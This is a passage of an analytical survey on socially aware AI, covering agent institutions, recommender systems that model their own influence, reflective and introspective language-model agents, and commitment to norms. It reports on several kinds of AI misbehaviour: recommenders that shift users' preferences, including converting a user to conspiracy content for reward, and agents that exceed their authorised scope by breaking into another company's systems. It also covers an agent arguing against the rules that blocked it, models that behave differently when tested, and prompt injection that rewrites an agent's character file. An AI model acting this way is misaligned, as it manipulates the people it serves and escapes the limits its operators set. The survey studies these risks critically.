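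Pitt and colleagues' results are too weak to support their conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution. They added the principles in only one order, so conflict resolution is the only one they left out while keeping the other five. Groups with graduated sanctions but no appeals procedure survived, and did slightly better than groups that had both. The cheating was also mild, and an agent that could empty the tank in one round would have been a much harder test.

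### Was it the voting that helped?

Voting brought the largest improvement in the table, from 39 to 99 per cent. When members did not vote, an outside program chose between the queue and the ration. It followed the same reasoning as the members but chose only once every 50 rounds, while members voted every round. Pitt and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly members could respond to changes.

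The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of participation from the benefit of speed. An outside program that applied the 75 per cent rule every round might have done just as well. The agents also had little power to make rules. They chose only between two methods of allocation, while the researchers set the penalties, the frequency of checks and the method of counting votes.

### The cost of watching one another

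In two further sets of runs, no member made honest mistakes, and the researchers varied how many members the monitor checked each round. Percentages in brackets again show the amount drawn.

| Members | No monitoring | 1% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | None ran dry (99%) | Very few ran dry (91%) | All ran dry before round 150 (20%) |
| Half cheat | All ran dry before round 160 (30%) | Almost 95% ran dry before round 175, the rest before round 410 (37%) | 30% ran dry before round 175, none later (65%) |

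Heavy monitoring could ruin an honest group because the checks used so much of the resource. Each check used 50 units, so checking ten members used 500 units a round. Members asked for 50 units on average in nine rounds out of ten, so 50 cheats each taking 20 per cent extra would remove about 450 units a round. At first, monitoring therefore used about as many units as the cheating it was meant to stop. It became worthwhile later because the group expelled every member it caught cheating, and heavy monitoring led to about twice as many expulsions as light monitoring.

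Pitt and colleagues infer that an institution needs to be self-aware, in the sense that it should track how honest its members are and choose its level of monitoring accordingly. Their experiments did not include such an institution, so the evidence for it is the losses that a badly chosen level caused.

The group might avoid most of those losses with a fairly simple rule, such as checking one member a round and moving to ten after several reports. If half the members cheat every round, the chance that ten checks in a row find no cheater is about one in a thousand, and ten checks use only 500 units in total. A richer model would be worthwhile in a harder situation, where honest members start to cheat once they notice that checks have become rare. To foresee that, the group would have to predict how its own decision changes its members' behaviour, which Rauwolf and colleagues consider the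 hardest level of norm-awareness.

### Agents that follow tradition

Agents can also disturb one another without sharing any rules. In 2010, a stock market crash wiped out about a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, partly because automated trading programs interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. In *Beyond goal-rationality*, Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis (2020) tested whether agents would be steadier if they sometimes followed tradition instead of pursuing their goals directly. They took this distinction between goal-directed and traditional action from the sociologist Max Weber.

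The agents move on a grid divided by a river. Each has to collect two objects, one on each bank, and needs a bridge made of two stones to cross. An agent can score at most 1 point and loses 0.1 for laying one stone or 0.3 for laying two. An agent that builds alone scores 0.7, two that share the work score 0.9 each, and one that crosses a bridge built by the other scores 1. The agents cannot perceive each other, so to each one, a bridge may simply appear or fail to appear.

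Each agent learns by evolution. Barnes and colleagues give it a population of 25 small neural networks. In every generation, they test three networks and replace the worst with an offspring of the other two. To add tradition, they give the replacement a 10 per cent chance of instead being a network in which each goal-setting weight is the median across the whole population. For comparison, they also tried giving it a 10 per cent chance of being a random network.

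They measured volatility in three ways: the standard deviation of an agent's score over time, the total size of its changes, and the number of generations in which it changed. For the scores 0.7, 0.7, −0.3 and 0.7, these are 0.5, 2.0 and 2. The main comparison used 100 runs for each type of action, with agents alone and in pairs.

In a first test, all ten goal-seeking agents learned the task alone within about 50,000 generations and kept the skill. When the researchers paired such agents without further learning, both agents in some pairs performed as before, while in other pairs one agent exploited its partner's bridge, or one or both failed. Barnes and colleagues report that adding traditional action reduced the volatility from such interference. *Social Action in Socially Situated Agents*, an earlier paper on the same idea, describes the outcome as a stable society whose agents could still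 achieve their goals. In her doctoral thesis, Barnes (2021) reaches the same general conclusion from three experimental studies.

A plausible explanation is that a median ignores extreme values, so it pulls the population back towards what has usually worked. This only partly resembles tradition. The custom enters through breeding, not through an agent's decision to follow it, and each agent imitates its own population rather than the neighbour causing the trouble. The method also needs no self-model or model of other agents. The result is evidence that pursuing a goal directly can be a poor strategy when other agents are present, but the improvement came from a mechanism much simpler than social awareness.

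### Rules that bind people

Pitt and colleagues suggest using their institutions for electricity grids and cloud computing, where the results would affect people. There is good reason to take Ostrom's principles seriously in groups of people and software agents, because her evidence came from human communities. The simulation adds little to that evidence, because its agents had a fixed degree of honesty and a programmed response to punishment, and its monitor never misread a meter. Five days without water could also ruin a farmer, whereas a program suspended for five rounds only loses points.

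Whether agents may rewrite norms that bind people depends partly on the kind of norm. Ostrom distinguished operational rules, such as this week's ration, from collective-choice rules, which govern how the group picks the ration, and constitutional rules, which govern who may decide how it is picked. The higher levels are harder to change. Farmers could let their programs switch between the queue and the ration every hour, but make any changes to penalties, membership or the minimum household supply themselves. Pitt and colleagues propose to model a constitution as a limit on which sets of rules a group can reach. If there are only a few such sets, people can examine each one beforehand, as the designers of care robots do with a fixed rule set.

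Ostrom's third principle, that people affected by a rule should help choose it, supports this division. The principle is hard to apply, though, because decisions in these systems come too fast for people to vote on every change, which is also why engineers want agents to govern themselves. People therefore have to consent to a range of rules in advance. A range that is safe in a wet year may be too generous in a drought, so people also need a way to suspend the agents' powers. This departs from the seventh principle, that outsiders should leave the group alone, but a group of programs has a weaker claim to independence than a village does.

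Norms that form through habit are harder to supervise than norms that agents vote on. If irrigation programs gradually learn to leave the early morning to the largest farm, the other farmers have no written rule to read and no decision to appeal. They would have to discover the pattern in the records of who took water and when.

A related problem is that agents that remember earlier dealings may keep following a rule after it has changed. *Governance by Design* (2026) uses the sociology of Talcott Parsons to propose institutions for internet-wide societies of AI agents. It places the institution that governs their interactions at one level, and each agent's goals, accumulated memory and internalised constraints at another. Changing a rule at the first level need not change what an agent has stored at the second. If farmers abolish the custom of the early mornings, a program that remembers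 it may go on leaving the water to the largest farm.

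## Recommender systems that model their own effect on people

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person, usually by predicting what they will click on or watch. Its choices can also change what they want to see next. Researchers who study this effect rarely use the term self-awareness, but they have worked out formally what information a system would need about its own influence on people. Having that information would be a form of public self-awareness, which a socially sensitive system would also need.

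### When a prediction changes what it predicts

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, the higher payments make a default more likely. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), this happens whenever a model's predictions concern people.

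Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that result when a company deploys a model with settings θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a single case z, its average error after deployment is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

They call this the performative risk, and use it to define two kinds of model:

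- A performatively stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that it produces itself. Retraining it on those data gives the same model again.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, when each candidate is judged on the data that it would produce.

Suppose a video service predicts how many minutes a day its users will spend on cookery videos, and shows more of these videos when the prediction is higher. Users watch 10 minutes a day on average without a predictor, and 10 + 0.5θ minutes when the system predicts θ.

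Engineers train the first model on the old data, so it predicts 10, and viewing rises to 15. They retrain it to predict 15, and viewing rises to 17.5. Further retraining moves the prediction toward 20, where it settles because a prediction of 20 leads to viewing of 10 + 0.5 · 20 = 20. The prediction is then exact on average, so checking its accuracy would not reveal that viewing has doubled. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictors can actively shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

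A system whose model includes the 0.5 can work out that its own prediction accounts for 10 of the 20 minutes. It could estimate the 0.5 from its history, since viewing rose by 2.5 minutes when the prediction rose by 5. This assumes nothing else changed, such as a popular baking contest starting on television. Once the prediction settles at 20, the system can no longer learn from new data how viewing responds to it, so it would have to vary its predictions on purpose to check the estimate.

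Retraining converges only if the effect is mild. With 1.2 in place of 0.5, the predictions would grow without limit, starting with 10, 22 and 36.4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if a small change in the model changes the data little enough, and if the error function is smooth and sufficiently curved.

### How accuracy can reward influence

In the cookery example, 20 is both the stable and the optimal prediction if the error is squared and the spread of users' viewing is the same whatever the average. The stable and optimal predictions can also differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Their formulas apply to a system that predicts whether a group of users will click on a political post. Suppose the true chance of a click is 70 per cent when the system predicts 50 per cent, and rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points added to the prediction.

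| Model | Prediction | True chance of a click | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overestimates clicks but has the smaller error, because people who nearly always click are easier to predict. A system that accounts for its own effect on people, and whose only goal is accuracy, therefore becomes more accurate by making them more predictable.

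Ignoring the effect is also unsafe. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods for finding a stable model arrive at the one with the highest performative risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the field's aim as finding models that operate well on the data they induce, but this aim doesn't settle whether the change is good for the people affected.

### Estimating a shift in preferences

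Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that a company estimate how a recommender would change its users' preferences before deploying it. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a neural network to infer each person's next preferences from her history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so engineers have to assume how preferences lead to choices, then adjust the network until it predicts the recorded choices well.
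3. Let the new recommender interact with the simulated users, and record how their preferences move.
4. Compare these shifts with others that seem safe, and penalise the recommender for differences.

Carroll and colleagues use two reference points for safety: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if she were shown items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. They score the items she chooses by her current preferences and by both reference points, then add the three scores.

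Suppose a user likes gardening, and a feed of conspiracy videos would change her tastes. With invented scores, the sum favours gardening even though the conspiracy feed would engage her slightly more:

| Feed | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Gardening videos | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

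The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes lay in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting their tastes there. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 ten-step histories and kept another 2,500 to check it.

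Researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement at the next step, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long term. In the first results, the recommenders were trained directly on simulated users and scored with full knowledge of how those users' preferences change. The published sums differ slightly from the totals of the columns.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed | Sum |
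|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty produced the most engagement, but users with their original preferences would have found its recommendations worthless. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss Carroll and colleagues call slight. The penalised recommender's three scores had a high sum partly because it was trained to maximise them.

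In a more informative test, Carroll and colleagues trained long-term recommenders entirely inside the learned model of users, without access to the users' true preferences. The penalised recommender had a true score of 15.52, which the model estimated at 15.15. The unpenalised one had a true score of 3.36, which the model estimated at 7.17. The model ranked them correctly, but it gave the harmful recommender about twice its true score. A company that approved every recommender above a fixed score could therefore have approved the harmful one.

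Real users would be harder to model because their preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a setting that rewarded manipulation.

### From foreseeing a shift to exploiting it

The penalised recommender and the manipulative one were trained using the same learned model of users and differed only in their objectives, as with Vanderelst and Winfield's shell-game robot.

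*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the incentive with a user called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates that step at −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and then rates each later conspiracy theory at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings over more than two steps does best by converting him.

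If the system judged everything by Bob's initial preferences, he would be protected here. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and could prevent him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. All eight either encouraged undesirable influence or made the system so cautious that in many settings it could do nothing.

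Engineers can also try to keep the learning algorithm from detecting the incentive to change users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting better or by changing its users, including by driving away those who are hard to predict. A short-sighted algorithm does not learn to change users on purpose, because the benefit comes only later.

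This protection is fragile. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Because it compares results over a longer period, it can favour learners that have made their users easier to predict. In a simulated news service, adding it made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, although the measure of success had not changed.

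As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in very simple tests but not in the simulated news service. Hiding the incentive also does not prevent accidental influence. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, even the short-sighted recommender pulled users away from their original tastes, though less than the long-term one did.

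A penalty acts more directly, but it can give the system an incentive to keep people as they are. Krueger and colleagues warn against this, since people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument. Another option is to keep the model of users out of training and use it only to vet finished recommenders. But if engineers keep producing recommenders until one passes, they may select one that exploits the model's mistakes.

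### Changing real feeds

Several recent experiments changed what volunteers saw on social media to measure how strongly a real feed affects people, which simulations cannot show. The experiments mostly studied affective polarization, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing political party. A common measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a party from 0 to 100 degrees.

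Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension moved flagged posts down for some people and added more of them for others. The study appeared in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

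*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Another did this and also moved down posts with insults and outrage. The other three added news from varied sources, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

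For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues studied X's existing feeds. In 2023 they paid users to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

The numbers of people below include the control groups. SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

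| Change to the feed | People and duration | Attitudes | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile political posts on X | 727, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | No significant change |
| More hostile political posts on X | 529, one week | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party | No significant change |
| Five alternative rankings, results combined | 9,386, six months | Polarization index down 0.027 SD, gap in warmth between the parties down 1.5 degrees | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 minutes a day |
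| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206, seven weeks | Views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative, no significant change in polarization | Engagement up 0.14 SD |
| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759, seven weeks | No significant change | No significant change |

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, and part of it came from participants cooling towards their own side. The effect on the polarization index is tiny, and it was one of only three significant effects among the ten main outcomes. Empathy, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change significantly. Many participants dropped out and only 3,739 answered the last survey, though the researchers found no sign that this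 biased the comparison.

Among the five rankings, adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 SD but made people's reported experience of social media worse by 0.068 SD. Moving constructive posts up and hostile ones down reduced polarization almost as much, by 0.042 SD, without significantly worsening reported experience. A platform designed to account for both outcomes would probably use the second ranking, but clicks and viewing times would not show that it was the better choice.

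None of these rankings used a model of its own effect on people. The programs evaluated the posts, and researchers measured the effects with surveys. Both browser-extension studies placed some of their survey questions directly in the feed, and a recommender might collect data for modeling its own effects in the same way. But detecting effects this small takes thousands of answers, so it could estimate its influence on a population much better than on any one person.

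### Nobody can observe the world without the system

To measure its own influence, a system needs a baseline. The random recommender in the 2022 simulation is a crude substitute for having no recommender, since people without one do not read posts at random. Gauthier and colleagues' results show that switching the algorithm off can be misleading, even though it seems more realistic.

In one study, a feed algorithm led people to follow conservative political activists, whom they continued to follow after it was switched off. A study that only switched the algorithm off would have found no effect and might have concluded that it never had one. The difference between the effects of switching it on and switching it off could also partly reflect differences between people, because those who started on the chronological feed were a minority who had not kept the default.

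This is also a problem for the basic theory, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. Under that assumption, viewing in the cookery example would drop back to 10 minutes as soon as the service removed the predictor. If people have subscribed to cookery channels in the meantime, viewing will stay higher, and a system that assumes a simple 0.5 will underestimate its effect.

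The experiments also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If a platform changed everyone's feed, politicians and journalists might write differently to suit the new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect this to reduce polarization further, but their design could not test it. A recommender can therefore estimate how the effects of two rankings would differ for a few users more reliably than it can estimate its total effect on society.

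### Who decides which shifts are harmful?

Even a perfect estimate of how a recommender shifts people's attitudes would not settle whether the shift is bad, so somebody has to choose whose norms to judge it by, as with care robots. Some people would welcome a feed that makes its users more conservative, and others would call it manipulation. Cooler feelings towards one's own party might be a sign of independent thought or a loss of solidarity.

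There is no mathematical way to make this choice. Carroll and colleagues note that Bob's ratings could be exactly the same if the AI were influencing him in a way that most people would approve of, such as encouraging him to take up exercise, which he hated at first and later loved.

### Why a platform might not want to know

Companies may prefer not to measure effects that could embarrass them or reduce their income. Piccardi and colleagues list platforms' lack of strong incentives as one reason earlier research gave mixed results. In the simulation, avoiding manipulation reduced engagement by almost a third.

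In the field studies, time spent on X rose under the alternative rankings, so a company does not always have to choose between its income and less polarized users. Browser extensions let outsiders run such tests without the platform's permission, but the extensions in these studies could not change feeds in mobile apps, where people do most of their browsing.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires providers of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for such effects. Under Article 34, they must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include illegal content and any actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.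 The assessment must cover how the design of their recommender systems influences these risks. Article 35 requires reasonable measures to reduce the risks, which can include testing and adapting the recommender.

This duty falls on the company, not its software. The company can meet it with surveys, experiments and staff who study the results, even if its recommender has no model of its effect on people. Such a model could help the company notice changes between annual assessments, but the company would remain responsible if the model were wrong.

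## Language-model agents and the proposal for reflective AI

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language-model agent is a program that connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and keeps calling the model until the task is finished. Companies give these agents work that people used to do, including decisions subject to laws and customs.

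People bring more than problem-solving to such work. An adult playing chess against a child, for example, may choose moves that show the child more of the game instead of winning quickly. In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, released as a preprint in March 2023 and published in 2024, Peter Lewis and the computer scientist Stefan Sarkadi called this ability reflection, wrote that mainstream AI lacked it completely, and sketched an agent that would have it.

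### A learning agent with a reflective layer

Lewis and Sarkadi start from a standard learning agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Its sensors take in information, a performance element chooses actions, and actuators carry them out. A critic judges the results, and a learning element uses those judgements to improve the performance element. This agent gets better at whatever the critic rewards, but no part of it checks whether the critic rewards the right thing.

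The proposed agent has a second layer for that purpose, adapted from the LRA-M loop. Reflective learning builds models of the agent, of others and of the norms that apply. Reflective reasoning puts questions to these models, and can then block an action or change what the critic rewards. Eight flows of information connect this layer to the rest of the agent, in four tiers:

| Tier | What it adds | Main information flows |
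|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks "what if" about an intended action, using models of itself and others | A governor intercepts the action and can block it |
| 2 | Learns and updates those models | Experience, norms found in the surroundings and new goals from designers pass through the models to the critic |
| 3 | Proposes several ways forward | Blocked actions become lessons for the learning element, and reasoning examines the current goals and the method of learning |
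| 4 | Describes what it has learned in new terms | Reasoning reorganises the models and then works with the result |

Ordinary feedback does not count as reflection here. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces fakes and another learns to detect them, so each improves in response to the other, but neither has a model of itself or of the contest.

With a governor, an agent does not need to relearn its behaviour whenever a norm changes. It can check each intended action against the new norm and, if the action violates the norm, get an alternative from the performance element. Winfield's consequence engine already does something like this for robots. Lewis and Sarkadi say that most of the parts exist, but researchers still have to work out how to connect them.

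### What the recruiting tool would have needed

The main example in the proposal for reflective AI is a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on its past hiring decisions. The tool discriminated against women applying for technical jobs. A professional recruiter might have noticed this, but the tool had no way to compare its choices with prevailing norms, so it could not stop or correct itself.

Suppose a similar tool receives applications from 100 men and 100 women with comparable qualifications, and shortlists 30 of the men and 12 of the women. No single rejection breaks a norm, so a governor that checked one application at a time would let them all through. To detect the disparity, the governor needs a model of the tool's pattern of choices. If men and women had the same chance of being shortlisted, a gap this large would appear only about once in 500 such batches. If the tool had instead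 picked three of ten men and one of ten women, the gap could easily be due to chance.

A tier 1 agent could block the shortlist of 42 and send it to a recruiter if engineers had given it a rule about unequal rates. At tier 2, it could learn such a rule from a new law or a recruiter's complaint. At tier 3, it could evaluate whether imitating past decisions serves the goal of hiring good people. At tier 4, it might form the concept of an indirect sign of gender from separate details, such as a women's college and a women's sports team.

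The first of these steps barely counts as reflection. A short program that compared the two rates every week would stop the same shortlists. The higher tiers could do more, but they could also learn the wrong norm. An agent that learned its norms by observing Amazon's hiring managers might have treated a preference for men as normal.

Lewis and Sarkadi insist that reflective AI would not excuse people from responsible practice or provide a technical fix for social problems. People would still have to check the training data for bias, find out who is affected and decide whether to use the tool at all.

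### Self-critique, memory and supervisors

Engineers have since built several kinds of feedback loop around language models. In Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), an agent writes a criticism of its failed attempt, stores it and reads it before trying again. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and then revises a single draft. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, reviews these methods and warns that self-evaluation is too unreliable to be the only check on a change. If a model misreads a clause in a contract, its criticism may well repeat the mistake. A failed software test, by contrast, gives the agent information from outside the model.

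Memory lets lessons last. The philosopher Holly Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, describes OpenClaw, a framework that keeps an agent's character and history in text files. The agent loads the files each time it starts, and can edit them. She calls a system autoreflective if it

- identifies itself as operating in an environment that acts on it;
- can describe parts of its own architecture or limits;
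- draws conclusions about its own state from those descriptions;
- acts on the conclusions and takes in the response.

A chatbot she created in 2024 did not meet this standard. It claimed that it would destroy cities with malicious code, and when she pointed out that it could not write the simplest Python program, the correction had no effect. She then studied the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using a dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. She describes three agents that she thinks meet all four criteria, and she thinks the timing of the posts rules out human authors. Posts are better evidence of what an agent can say about itself than of how far those statements guide its other actions.

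Editable files also create a weakness, because an attacker can hide instructions in text the agent reads and get it to rewrite the file that describes its character.

A third approach puts the reflection in a separate program. Cruz (2025), in *VIGIL*, describes a supervisor that reads another agent's logs, usually covering the last 12 to 24 hours. Fixed rules give each event a label such as "frustration" and a strength between 0 and 1 that halves every 12 hours. The supervisor uses these labels only as records for finding recurring faults. It then rewrites one section of the agent's instructions and proposes changes to the agent's code.

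Cruz tested VIGIL on twelve logged events from an agent built for the test. The agent told users that it had set their reminders an average of 97 seconds before the server confirmed this. VIGIL detected the fault and proposed waiting for confirmation. VIGIL's own diagnostic step also crashed, and it reported the cause and suggested a repair, which a person then made. This is a useful demonstration, but one short log from a purpose-built agent cannot show how often such diagnoses are right. VIGIL also analyses events after they happen, so it cannot stop a harmful action.

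Current agents have counterparts to most of the flows that Lewis and Sarkadi propose:

| Proposed flow | Closest counterpart | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an intended action | Permission checks and requests for approval | They rarely predict how an action bears on a norm |
| Learning from experience | Memory files and stored criticisms | The underlying model usually stays the same |
| Taking in new norms and goals | Instructions and policies that the agent reads | Planted text can pass for a real instruction |
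| Learning from blocked or failed actions | Reflexion, VIGIL | Self-evaluation is unreliable |
| Examining current goals | The agent can write about whether it is stuck | The answer need not change what training rewarded |
| Examining how it learns | Experimental agents that rewrite their own code or skills | Gains on benchmarks may not carry over to other tasks |
| Describing its models in new terms | Summaries of long histories | A summary may only shorten the old description |

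The claim that mainstream AI lacks reflection is therefore out of date, at least for agents. But in many of these loops the same language model produces the action, the criticism and the record of what happened, so it matters how much a model can detect about itself.

### Detecting an injected concept

Asking a model about its internal states does not settle this, because it may produce a plausible answer that has nothing to do with them. Jack Lindsey dealt with the problem in 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by creating internal states whose content he already knew:

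1. Find a pattern of numbers inside the model that represents a concept, such as poetry.
2. Add this pattern to the model's internal activity during an unrelated conversation.
3. Ask whether the model detects an "injected thought" and, if so, what it is about.
4. Ask the same question without an injection, to count false alarms.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of cases and gave almost no false alarms, according to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). With so few false alarms, a "yes" is strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contain an injection, the chance of one after a "no" is still

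(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

An operator could use such a report as an alarm but not as an all-clear.

The wording of the reports is less informative than their timing and accuracy. After an injection of "poetry", one model described "a gentle intrusion or a whisper" and then doubted whether it had detected anything. Models learn from human writing about inner life, so such phrases are not evidence that the models have experiences.

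Later work suggests that detecting a disturbance and identifying it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open-source models. These models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably name the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". An agent that had to report a change in its own goals would need to identify the change as well as detect it.

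In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models answered in the assistant persona they acquire in later training. They conclude that this later training largely brings out the ability. They also cite Rivera and Africa (2026), who raised detection to up to 95.5 per cent with a small amount of extra training. Rivera and Africa's models named 71.2 per cent of concepts not included in the training, again without false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that even a fairly small model of seven billion parameters could learn to report injections.

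Engineers can therefore improve this kind of self-report. It is still unclear how well a detector trained on artificial disturbances would work on natural faults. The 20 per cent figure also comes from models that Anthropic has since replaced, so it is weak evidence about the company's current models.

### Predicting its own success

An agent can use knowledge about itself before it starts a task, to decide whether to attempt it or pass it on. If success is worth 1, failure costs c and the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth on average

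p − (1 − p) · c

The expected gain from an attempt is positive only if the chance of success, p, is greater than c/(1 + c), where a success is worth 1 and a failure loses c. If c is 4, the agent should go ahead only when its chance of success exceeds 80 per cent. An agent that estimates its chance at 85 per cent expects to gain 0.25 per attempt. If its real chance is 60 per cent, it loses 1 per attempt on average.

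Holly Lewis summarises two studies of self-knowledge in language models. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models were reasonably well calibrated about what they know. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on records of that behaviour. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than calibration is, because the other model had the kind of information available to an outside observer.

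Other studies in the review by Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, support the same conclusion. Models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that tendency when asked. Some models could partly recognise text they had written, though this depended on the question's wording.

Agents have more difficulty predicting their own success on long tasks, because a small error in judging single steps can make a prediction about the whole task useless. An agent with a 98 per cent chance of success at each of 20 independent steps completes the task about 67 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it completes the task only about 36 per cent of the time. This sensitivity to small errors is a reason to combine an agent's own estimate with its record on similar tasks, as a system called MetaCogAgent does when it divides work among specialist agents.

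### Self-knowledge and staying within scope

An agent can describe itself well and still break a rule. Holly Lewis describes Tom, an agent that wrote and edited Wikipedia articles until editors blocked it. In a blog post, Tom conceded that it was a bot and observed that Wikipedia's rules assume a person who can answer for the edits. It used this self-description to argue that the policy on bots was misguided.

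More serious cases concern authorised scope, the set of systems and actions an agent's operator has approved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR, which evaluates AI models. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These reports show that capable agents can fail to keep to their limits, but not whether more self-knowledge would have helped, because they did not measure it.

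To stay within scope, an agent has to represent the limits of its task, detect that an action would cross them, and rank them above finishing the task. Better self-knowledge can help with detection. For instance, an agent may recognise that its password gives access to more systems than the task requires. The ranking has to come from its training, its instructions or an outside control. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which makes the test less informative about its behaviour elsewhere.

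### The case for reflection as commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that one kind of reflection does establish a commitment to a norm. He first distinguishes commitment from conformity. A person who breaks a norm can still be committed to it if she accepts criticism and tries to do better. A machine that merely conforms deserves no praise for it. He thinks nobody can yet read beliefs or intentions from a model's internal activity, so he looks for a behavioural test.

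The test concerns constraints, facts about a system that limit its performance, such as its memory, its available time or misleading text in its input. Let S(C) be the strategies open to a system with constraints C. The system is resource-rational if it uses the strategy in S(C) that best serves a given goal. It has a meta-reflective capacity toward that goal if it remains resource-rational when someone changes its constraints, even if the change requires a new strategy. Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment to the goal.

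Commitments can be stronger or weaker. One vegan eats meat to be polite, while another does so only when starving. Fleig-Goldstein calls a commitment stronger than another if the constraints that break it are a proper subset of those that break the other. For example, suppose that three coding agents must repair a program without entering the customer database. A tester makes the task harder in three ways, with these invented results:

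| Change | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time available | Stays out | Stays out | Enters |
| No test data | Enters | Stays out | Stays out |
| A file falsely claims that the owner has given permission | Enters | Enters | Stays out |

Agent B has a stronger commitment than agent A, because two changes defeat A's commitment and only one of them defeats B's. Neither B's commitment nor C's is stronger than the other, since different changes defeat them. Comparing the agents this way is more useful to an operator than a single score, because it shows when each agent needs supervision.

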